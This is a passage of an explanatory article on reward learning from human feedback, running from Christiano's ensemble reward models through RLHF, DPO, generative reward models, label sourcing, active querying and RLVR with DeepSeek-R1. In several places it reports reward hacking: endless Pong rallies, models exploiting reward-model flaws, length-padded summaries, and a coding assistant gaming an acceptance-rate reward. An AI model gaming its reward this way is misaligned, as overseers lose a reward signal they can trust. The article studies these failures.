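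The system trains an ensemble of three networks, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward is the average of their rescaled predictions. For each network, the system sets aside about 37% of the data to check that the network has not just memorised the answers. The system also uses disagreement between the networks to help choose which clips to show next.

### Results on robots and games

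The researchers first used tasks that already had a reward, but hid the reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens. They also stopped telling the agent when an episode ended, because if episodes end when the robot falls over, the agent can infer that falling is bad. They compared labels from people with labels that a computer generated from the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as computer-generated ones to equally useful, except on Ant, a task with a walking robot, where they were more useful. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which gave it a useful intermediate goal.

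On seven Atari games, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The results varied more:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Beam Rider and Pong | With 3,300 computer-generated labels, the agent matched or came close to one trained on the score |
| Seaquest | With computer-generated labels, the agent eventually came close, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders and Breakout | With computer-generated labels, the agent improved a lot but never caught up |
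| Qbert | With human labels, the agent failed to beat the first level |
| Enduro, a driving game | With human labels, the agent beat one trained on the score by the same algorithm |

The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing to judge. In Enduro, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from early on.

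The Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. People took around five hours to judge the 5,500 pairs of clips, which covered 275,000 of those steps, about 0.55%. With a learned reward model, an agent can therefore learn during episodes in which nobody responds, so one premise of the argument against live feedback no longer holds.

The researchers also taught agents three behaviours for which no reward existed. The one-legged robot learned repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI, it practised for about 70 simulated hours, and its backflips looked more elegant than those from the hand-written formula. Another robot learned from 800 comparisons to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

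The researchers estimated that training an Atari agent cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The labour figure assumes that providing 5,000 labels took five hours at the US minimum wage. At these prices, free labels would have cut the total by only about 60%. Labels from a doctor or a programmer would make up a much larger share of the cost.

Real people gave feedback in only one run per task, which makes 15 runs on the existing tasks, plus the three new behaviours. The researchers themselves gave the feedback on two of the robot tasks and all three new behaviours. The results with computer-generated labels are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. The Qbert failure, for instance, comes from a single run, so it may partly reflect chance or the labellers' habits.

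### Why judgements have to keep arriving

Christiano and colleagues then ran an *ablation* study, removing parts of their system one at a time. These experiments all used computer-generated labels. In one, the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training, and the agent then practised with no further feedback.

This worked badly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. They played rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

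Every label in this experiment agreed with the true score, so human error did not cause the failure. The researchers attribute it to a change in the situations the agent encountered. Early clips show an agent that has barely learned to play, so they probably contain many missed balls and few winning shots. The reward model can therefore learn that missing is bad without learning that scoring is good. Once the agent stops missing, this partial reward gives it no incentive to play differently.

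Further comparisons can correct the problem. If a person compares a clip of an endless rally with one in which the agent wins a point, they will choose the second clip. The reward model then learns that scoring is worth more than keeping the ball in play.

In the full system, comparisons continued throughout training but became less frequent. On the robot tasks, a quarter of them came from an untrained policy at the start. After T steps, the labelling rate was proportional to

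2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The rate therefore halved after 2 million steps and fell to a fifth of its initial value after 8 million. On Atari, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips did not outweigh new ones.

People must therefore keep judging as the agent's behaviour changes, but they do not have to be present during any particular episode. The table-clearing robot's trainer could come back at 8 a.m. and compare clips from the night's recordings. At four seconds per answer, 150 comparisons would take ten minutes. However, the robot could start exploiting a flaw in its reward model at 7 p.m. and practise the wrong behaviour for 13 hours before the trainer returns. How long a robot can safely work alone depends partly on how quickly its behaviour is changing.

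### From robots to language models

The same method works on text. The language model is the policy, and an episode is one complete answer. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score. With x for the prompt and y₁ and y₂ for the answers, the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

This is the earlier formula with the top and bottom divided by exp(R₁). Each answer gets one reward for the whole text instead of a sum of rewards over steps. To build this reward model, researchers usually start with a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number.

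In 2019, OpenAI applied the method to GPT‑2, an early language model, using 60,000 human labels for summarisation. The researchers asked the labellers only to make sure the summaries were accurate. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the labellers preferred summaries made of sentences copied straight from the source, so the model learned to copy.

For the 2020 study *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected a larger set of comparisons. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, outperformed one with 12 billion parameters that had learned only by imitating human-written summaries. A reward model learns from the choices people actually make, including those that conflict with the researchers' intentions. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, which describes the same work,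 adds that the labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models wrote summaries of the maximum length.

By 2022, researchers were using the method to train general assistants. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes collecting comparisons from successive versions of the assistant. In the last phase, the researchers updated the models and gathered new data about weekly.

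This schedule follows the same principle as the continuing comparisons in Pong. Lambert writes that comparisons work best when they cover answers from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. He describes a typical contract with a data supplier as six weeks of weekly deliveries. A small contract costs about $500,000. Buyers often discard more of the early batches because of poor quality, and they hope the model will improve by the fourth or fifth week.

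Some developers skip the reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with the following quantity in place of the reward:

β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, and β controls how far the two may differ. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected answers less likely, relative to the frozen copy. DPO is simpler than using a separate reward model, but in its basic form the model learns only from labeled pairs. A separate reward model can also score millions of new answers that nobody has judged.

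### Reward models that reason before they judge

Many reward models from 2025 and 2026 still output a single number and are trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes one that learned from scientists' ratings of AI-written research hypotheses. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons by pairing hypotheses that had received different scores. The model gives each hypothesis a separate reward for each quality the scientists rated.

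A newer type, the *generative reward model*, writes out some reasoning before it gives a verdict. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) shows how this works for AI agents that handle personal information. The reward model reads a task and two responses, and then does the following:

1. It writes a short line of reasoning.
2. It states whether each response leaks private information.
3. It gives a preference score between −2 and +2.

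The researchers train this reward model with reinforcement learning too, rewarding it for matching the annotators' average vote and their labels for leaks. The finished model then supplies the reward for training the agent. For each task, the agent produces several responses, and the reward model compares every pair. Eight responses would require 28 comparisons, so this takes more computing than scoring each response once.

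NVIDIA used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters to train Nemotron-Cascade 2, a language model it released in March 2026. The training data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) include two sets of human preferences and one of synthetic safety data. One of the human sets comes from the open collection in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which also trains generative reward models to predict people's rankings.

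Reward models seem to judge more accurately when they write out their reasoning first. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), models that did so were more accurate at every size tested than models that gave only an answer, although the advantage varied. Accuracy here means agreement with another model, which was an imperfect stand-in for readers and agreed with 79% of their votes on pairs of stories.

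### How many labels still come from people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail where a reward model's labels come from. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million of them for training. Fewer than 500,000 pairs, less than 2% of the training set, went through full human verification.

The real share may be much lower. The team produced about 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for roughly nine months, which comes to around 80,000 to 120,000, or less than 0.5% of 26 million. Each annotation took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70.

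The work had two stages. The first consisted of eight rounds, each with these steps:

1. People labelled some pairs to create a trusted "gold" set.
2. The team trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the gold set.
3. The system searched for unlabelled pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Language models labelled these new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in front of them.

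In the second stage, the system checked tens of millions more pairs without human help. It used the best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-verified pairs. Language models judged many of the pairs whose existing labels conflicted with the first of these models.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs had 8 billion parameters and averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. A language model trained with the new reward model averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat ability, compared with 34.4 when trained with the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter reward model.

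The small human contribution was important. In a test on the first round, selecting pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Selection by people raised it by 2.3 points. In another experiment, the gain depended on what the human annotators had to work with:

| What the annotators had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
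| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also guidelines and a description of what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

Labels based on a quick human opinion helped little more than a language model's labels. The most helpful labels came from people who checked facts, had code run and made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues count these as human labels, even though AI systems wrote the guidelines and helped with the checking.

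They also relabelled the gold set in several ways to see which labels best matched the originals. On questions with a fairly objective answer, language models alone matched 75% of the original labels, people without AI tools matched 81%, and language models guided by similar human-labelled examples matched 93%. On subjective questions, the figures were 63%, 76% and 84%. The original labels came from people who had AI tools, which may favour methods that also use AI.

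Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, are more favourable to labels from AI. They estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30, while a synthetic one, in which AI produces both the conversation and the label, costs one or two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They spent equal amounts on each kind and used DPO to train three language models.

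Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars' worth, after which the models stopped improving or got slightly worse. Human data kept improving the models for longer. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than the best versions trained on synthetic data. In summarisation, human data did not catch up with synthetic data at any budget.

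These results seem to conflict with Skywork's, but the experiments differ. The Skywork team tested whether language models could improve a collection of existing pairs, and scored the resulting reward models on benchmarks. Banerjee and colleagues generated new conversations and scored the resulting language models with an AI judge. That judge may prefer some of the same kinds of responses as the AI that labelled the synthetic data. The judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other, but both annotators were authors of the paper and they checked only 50 comparisons per task.

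Disagreement between people also makes AI labels hard to assess. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), an AI judge relabelled 155,577 comparisons that people had already labelled, and matched the human label 68% of the time. For comparison, Banerjee and colleagues cite a 63% agreement rate between annotators in Anthropic's 2022 study of helpfulness. Neither figure shows how often the AI was wrong, because the human label is sometimes a matter of taste.

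*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes a reward model for stories that learns first from human judgements and then also from pairs on which several leading language models agree. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes human annotation from reward-model training. The model creates its own labels and relies on those that stay consistent over time. This makes training more stable, but consistent labels can still misrepresent what people want.

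No comparable figures exist for the most widely used commercial models. Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to the method use AI feedback or an existing reward model instead of collecting human data. An existing reward model may have been trained on judgements that people made years earlier about older models' answers.

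## Getting more from few human judgements

People have to keep supplying new comparisons as an agent's behaviour changes, so researchers have looked for ways for the agent to learn more from each one. *Feedback efficiency* is how well an agent performs after a given number of human judgements, and *sample efficiency* is how well it performs after a given number of trials.

Suppose a table-clearing robot needs 10,000 attempts and 500 human comparisons to become reliable. An algorithm that reuses old recordings might cut the attempts to 2,000, but the reward model would still need 500 comparisons. This improves sample efficiency but not feedback efficiency. Choosing better clips to compare might cut the comparisons to 100 and leave the attempts at 10,000. Christiano's 2016 formula, N + 1000F, where N is the number of attempts and F the number of comparisons, gives the original setup a score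 of 510,000. Reusing recordings lowers the score only to 502,000, while choosing better clips lowers it to 110,000.

### Asking where reward models disagree

An agent that practises all night records far more clips than anyone will compare. *Active querying* means choosing the questions whose answers should be most useful, instead of picking clips at random. Christiano and colleagues did this with their ensemble of reward models:

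1. The system draws a large number of random pairs of clips.
2. Each network predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first clip in each pair.
3. The system shows people the pairs for which the predictions vary most.

Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for another. The average is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is about 0.107 for the first and zero for the second. The second pair may show two equally good attempts, so an answer would teach the networks little. Entropy sampling, a simpler method, selects pairs whose average prediction is close to 0.5, so it would rate these two pairs as equally useful.

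Christiano and colleagues found that choosing questions by disagreement made the agent perform worse on some tasks. Later results are also mixed. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random choice when teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk, but neither helped on two simpler robots.

The benefit of choosing questions by how much the networks disagree also depends on how many labels have already been collected. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested this on recordings of a simulated running robot. With 50 initial comparisons, the agent scored 41.6 when later questions were chosen by disagreement and 34.2 when they were chosen at random. The advantage was smaller with 25 initial comparisons, probably because the networks had learned too little for their disagreement to be informative. It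 was also smaller with 100, which seemed to be enough to train a good reward model without active querying.

*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with different priorities, gained only modestly from choosing the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times larger than needed. How much behaviour each question showed mattered more than which clips were chosen. But longer clips take longer to watch, so asking fewer questions does not always save people time.

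### The value of an answer

Disagreement shows where the reward model has something to learn. The *value of information* is how much better the agent would perform if it knew the answer. Krueger and colleagues, who first presented their work in 2016, studied this with an agent that pays a cost c each time it observes a reward. One of their estimates compares an agent that knows the reward for action a in state s with one that does not:

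value of information = average of [return of the informed agent − return of the ignorant agent]

The average runs over the environments the agent considers possible. If both agents would act the same way, the answer is worth nothing. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so knowing the reward for that position cannot improve any move. Similarly, three reward models might assign very different rewards to a fully laid table, but the table-clearing robot starts every episode with the table fully laid, so resolving the disagreement would not change how it acts.

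Choosing comparisons by how much reward models disagree can also miss errors that the models share. In Pong, several networks trained on the same early clips might all give a high reward to endless rallies. A comparison between a rally and a winning shot would then be very useful, but this method would not prioritise it because the networks' predictions would be similar.

Krueger and colleagues turn the estimate into a number of questions for each state and action:

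number of questions = k × episodes remaining × value of information / c

The setting k controls how readily the agent asks. If k = 1, an answer is worth 0.01 per episode, 1,000 episodes remain and the cost is 2, the agent should ask five times.

They tested this in a corridor of ten states that forks near the end. Only the two final states are worth asking about, because the agent passes through the others whatever it does. Methods based on the value of information did best in this corridor. In a plain chain of ten states, these methods asked too many questions and did worse than methods that simulated a whole plan of questioning in advance. These were small, preliminary experiments. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an environment that forks at the start instead. There the agent should ask about every state, since all the rewards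 affect which branch it should take.

A single answer also rarely changes which option looks best. An agent that values questions one at a time may therefore conclude that none is worth the cost and stop too early. For repeated choices among fixed options, Krueger and colleagues estimate m, the number of answers in a row that could change the agent's mind. The agent keeps asking as long as

c × m < α × expected loss from committing to the current favourite

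where α is another setting. If answers cost 2 each, m is 30 and α is 1, the agent keeps asking while the expected loss is above 60.

These calculations are practical only in small environments. The exact value of a question depends on how the agent would behave after each possible answer, so with a neural network that learns from images, the researchers would have to retrain the agent for every answer. Disagreement takes much less computation, so systems use it even though it can lead them to ask the wrong questions.

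### Reusing practice that nobody has judged

When a reward model changes, the rewards stored with old recordings go out of date. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by using on-policy algorithms, which need more trials. Lee and colleagues argue that these algorithms also need more human feedback. Their system, PEBBLE, keeps the recordings and recalculates all their rewards each time it updates the reward model.

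Suppose the table-clearing robot makes 560 attempts overnight, and its reward model wrongly gives high scores to stacking bowls that still contain food. In the morning, the trainer compares some clips and corrects the model. PEBBLE would then rescore all 560 attempts, and the robot could learn from them without repeating any.

PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone gives feedback. An untrained robot mostly twitches, which gives people little to compare. During this phase, the agent earns a reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited:

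reward = log(distance from this state to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states)

The agent therefore tries many kinds of movement, and the first comparisons can cover more varied behaviour.

With 1,400 computer-generated comparisons per task, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. The researchers' version of the 2017 method did not match its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. When they removed parts of PEBBLE, they found that both the rescoring and the early exploration helped.

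The researchers also gave feedback themselves, and taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The two backflips were not scored on a common measure, so this does not prove an eighteenfold gain. In another test, a two-legged robot trained on a hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, a robot trained with PEBBLE walked on both legs.

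#### Adding machine labels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, extended PEBBLE by letting the reward model label some pairs itself. For each unjudged pair, it predicts which clip a person would prefer. If its confidence is above a threshold τ, the system treats the prediction as a label:

loss = loss on human labels + λ × loss on confident machine labels

The threshold was 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. In the Bradley-Terry model, a confidence of 0.99 requires the total predicted rewards of the two clips to differ by about 4.6. In the earlier example of scraping leftovers and stacking a dirty bowl, the totals were 2 and 1, which gives a confidence of only 0.73, so the system would ignore that pair.

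SURF lets a model learn from its own predictions by using them to label full clips, then training the model on shortened versions of those clips. If the model is confident about two full clips but less sure about the shortened ones, it learns to make its predictions consistent. SURF also shortens human-labelled clips, assuming that a slightly different start or end would not change the person's answer. The two shortened clips in a pair are the same length because the model adds up rewards over time.

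In a simulated task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE needed about 2,500. On a walking task, SURF's advantage was greatest with 50 or 100 comparisons. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.95 reduced performance, presumably because more of the machine labels were wrong.

The comparisons in these experiments came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. People make mistakes, and a reward model that learns one with high confidence could repeat it in thousands of machine labels. Machine labels also cannot provide information about anything people have never judged.

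In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) trained a separate model on the first comparisons to imitate the labeller, then used it to label some of the later ones. They report that this replaced up to 30% of the human input without much loss of performance on simulated robots. Here too, the labeller was a program rather than a person.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

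Active querying usually selects from things the agent has already done. If a robot has never knocked a glass off a table, there is no clip of it for people to judge, and recording one would break a glass. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) solves this by asking people about imagined trajectories. Its method, ReQueST, generates them with a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next.

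ReQueST searches for four kinds of imagined behaviour:

| Behaviour it searches for | Reason to ask a person about it |
|---|---|
| The reward models disagree | The answer is likely to change their predictions |
| The predicted reward is very high | The reward model may be overrating bad behaviour |
| The predicted reward is very low | The training data may contain too few unsafe examples |
| It differs from everything already judged | Early disagreement estimates are unreliable, so variety helps |

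For each kind, it looks for the trajectory that maximises

usefulness score + λ × log(probability of the trajectory under the world model)

Raising λ makes the trajectories more realistic. Realistic trajectories worked best in a car-racing game, but in a navigation task the method needed to show unlikely positions.

In that task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. Methods that used feedback only on real experience never learned about the trap, and their agents got caught in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model identified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. The researchers had designed the task to favour questions about imagined situations, and a program supplied the answers.

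*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors first explored the arena for a total of 160 hours to provide training data for the world model. A contractor then watched clips generated by the world model and drew a curve showing how good each moment was, which took 10 hours in all.

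Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with an ordinary reinforcement learner. Most of the remaining ones were falls by the contractors while they explored. On average, the agent ate two of the three apples. The contractors used their curves to rate closeness to an apple, so the researchers also had to write a bonus for eating one. Without it, the agent might have stood next to an apple indefinitely.

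Only 6% of the human time went into judging behaviour. ReQueST therefore needed few judgements, but it took a lot of human time for a single task. Reddy and colleagues note that a world model can serve many later tasks in the same environment, which would spread the time spent on exploration across those tasks.

### Fewer labels for language models

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), reports a much larger gain in feedback efficiency. They trained a version of the language model Gemma with 9 billion parameters. The model wrote at least two responses to each of up to 200,000 different prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics, and a simulated person chose between two of the responses to each prompt.

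The researchers compared four ways of collecting and using these choices:

| Method | Where the responses come from | When learning happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | After all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The most recently trained model | After every 400 batches, starting again from the original model |
| Online | The current model | After every batch of 64 choices |
| Information-directed | The current model, with pairs chosen by disagreement | After every batch of 64 choices |

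The last two methods generate 16 responses to each prompt. The online method shows the simulated person a random pair. The information-directed method picks the pair, out of all 120 possible pairs, on which 100 small reward networks disagree most. These networks share most of their structure, so they add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

One prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, and one pair of responses to it was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Asking people to choose between them reveals little about what they want. The networks disagreed much more about a pair in which one response called the comment positive and the other neutral.

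#### The affirmative nudge

The language model learns from the predicted probability p that a person would choose a response over its partner. Without the nudge, the signal for the response is

p − 1/2

If p is 0.7, the preferred response gets +0.2 and the other gets −0.2. The researchers found that online training of this kind improved at first but then got much worse.

They prevented this by adding a small positive number ε, the *affirmative nudge*, to both signals. If ε were 0.05, the signals would become +0.25 and −0.15, so training would strengthen good responses more than it weakened bad ones. A lower learning rate also delayed the collapse, but the final model was worse. The researchers do not explain why the nudge works. It may help because making a response less likely does not control which responses become more likely in its place.

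#### How far the result goes

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the offline method with 200,000, a more than tenfold gain in feedback efficiency. The gain in sample efficiency was much smaller. Based on the descriptions of the algorithms, the information-directed method generates about 32 responses per choice, or 640,000 for 20,000 choices, while the offline method generates about four per choice, or 800,000 for 200,000 choices.

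All the choices in the experiment came from a simulated person, a reward model trained on real human feedback and based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is larger than the language models being trained. Its choices included some randomness, but it did not get tired or change its standards. The same reward model also judged the finished language models. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns this reward model's preferences efficiently, but real people might prefer different responses. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results should carry over to real people because the simulator is more complex than the models trained on its choices.

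The online methods also need people to give answers during training. Their 20,000 choices are split into about 313 batches, and training can't continue until each batch is answered. The offline method needs ten times as many choices, but people can make them all in advance. The difference matters little to a company with labellers always on call, but a small team might find it easier to organise 200,000 answers through a one-off contract.

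The researchers also predict that a million choices with their method would match a billion with the offline method, a gain of 1,000 times. They fitted this curve to each method's win rate, the average probability that the simulator prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. At the same win rate, the number of choices the offline method needs grows as a power of the number the other method needs. The exponent is the ratio of their values of b. The reported figures imply a ratio of about 2.2, since the offline method needs 200,000 choices to match the other method's 20,000, and a billion to match its million. If the ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million choices would be about 230 times rather than 1,000. The prediction also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times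 as many choices as the experiment used.

Each episode was a single response to a prompt, and the researchers leave longer conversations and agents to future work. An agent's early action may matter only much later, so choosing a useful comparison would also involve credit assignment.

### Feedback from people using a product

People also reveal judgements while they use a product for their own purposes. A programmer may accept a coding assistant's suggestion, edit it or delete it. The developer can record these reactions and use them as rewards at almost no extra cost. Detailed feedback is harder to get. Krueger and colleagues give high-quality feedback from users of a web application as an example of a reward that may be expensive.

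If a user accepts a suggestion, it looked good enough to them at that moment. They may not have read it closely, and a bug may appear weeks later. A rejection is also ambiguous, because the user may have changed their mind about what to write. If the user does nothing, that is as hard to interpret as silence from a TAMER trainer.

How a developer turns these reactions into a reward also affects what the assistant learns. Suppose the reward is the acceptance rate, and users accept 30 of 100 suggestions. If only 5 of those 30 were among the 50 least promising, withholding those 50 would raise the rate to 50%, but users would get five fewer useful suggestions. Rewarding only the number of accepted suggestions avoids this, but gives the assistant no reason to withhold bad ones.

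A developer could give each accepted suggestion a reward of 1 and subtract c for each rejected one. If the chance of acceptance is p, making the suggestion raises the expected reward when

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 0.5, the assistant should make a suggestion only if p, the chance that the user wants it, is above one in three. Users' clicks can help estimate p, but somebody still has to choose c, which represents how annoying an unwanted suggestion is.

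Active querying is also harder to justify with users than with labellers, who are paid to read the answers. The most informative pair may include a poor answer, such as the response that called a positive comment neutral, and a user who came for help may act on it.

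## Rewards from tests, rubrics and AI judges

A computer can score some tasks without human feedback. It can compare the answer to a maths problem with a known solution, or run a program against a set of tests. Where no single answer is right, people can write a rubric listing what a good answer should contain and have a language model check each point. In both cases people do most of their judging before training begins, and the computer can then score millions of episodes without supervision.

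| Reward | How the computer calculates it | Where the human judgement sits |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | A fixed program compares the result with a known answer, runs tests or checks a proof | In the answer key, the tests or the rules of the checker |
| Rubric reward | A language model checks the answer against a written list of criteria | In the criteria |
| AI judge | A language model scores answers or picks the better one | In the judge's own training and its instructions |

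These types of reward overlap in practice. A rubric reward also depends on the language model that applies the rubric, and an AI judge may have a correct answer to compare with.

### DeepSeek-R1

Researchers call training on the first kind of reward *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a prominent example in its January 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a language model that had only learned to predict text, without first showing it human-written solutions to copy.

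The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer to a maths problem matched the answer key, and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, it was based on running the model's code on test cases. The format reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer, but neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound.

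The reasoning problems consisted of 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. The researchers left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. A correct answer is stronger evidence of reasoning on some of the included problems than on others, since a random guess at a four-option science question earns the full accuracy reward a quarter of the time.

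The researchers chose not to use a learned reward model for these problems because they had found that a policy can exploit such a model's errors during long training, and because retraining the model takes extra computing.

#### Advantages from a group of answers

DeepSeek's learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy write several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

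Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the correct answer and 0.0625 for each of the others. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. The advantages are therefore

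- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The policy-gradient update then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Other groups of four give different results:

| Rewards | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
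| All 1 or all 0 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore has a large effect, while a question that the policy always or never answers correctly has none. (In the last row the standard deviation is zero, so implementations set the advantage to zero.)

Older algorithms usually estimate the advantage with a second network that predicts the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is often about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. The prediction is also hard, because a model may write half a page of working, then find a mistake and start again. GRPO estimates the advantage from the final scores alone, without a second network.

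Two further terms keep each update small. The first removes the incentive to change an answer's probability beyond a set range. If the limit were 20%, there would be no gain from making a good answer more than 20% more likely than it was when the policy generated it. The second penalises the policy for moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps.

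#### What the training achieved

The run lasted 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent one minute grading each answer would need almost 89,000 hours, or about 44 years of full-time work.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of its 16 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. Both final figures are above the average for human contestants. The answers also grew much longer during training, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives, although none of these changes was directly rewarded.

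However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. To build the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added example conversations, a reward for keeping to one language and reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, acted as the AI judge that supplied comparisons for the helpfulness model. It compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled because judges can favour whichever answer comes first.

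| Test | R1-Zero | Before the last stage | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs fixed (%) | 43.2 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, quality of general answers | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, quality of general answers | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on answer keys alone left the model weak on the last two tests, and the stage that added reward models raised both scores considerably. Part of the ArenaHard increase may come from the judging method, because DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons using instructions in that test's format.

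The researchers used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. By contrast, R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps.

### How long training keeps paying off

If scoring costs almost nothing, a developer can keep training for as long as the results justify the cost of computing. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the gains would run out. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one specialised processor) and trained mainly on maths problems with known answers.

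They found that the pass rate R, the average share of correct answers, follows an S-shaped curve as computing C increases:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the amount of computing that achieves half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For illustration, take a starting rate of 0.21, a ceiling of 0.61, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 2:

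| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.41 | – |
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 8,000 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

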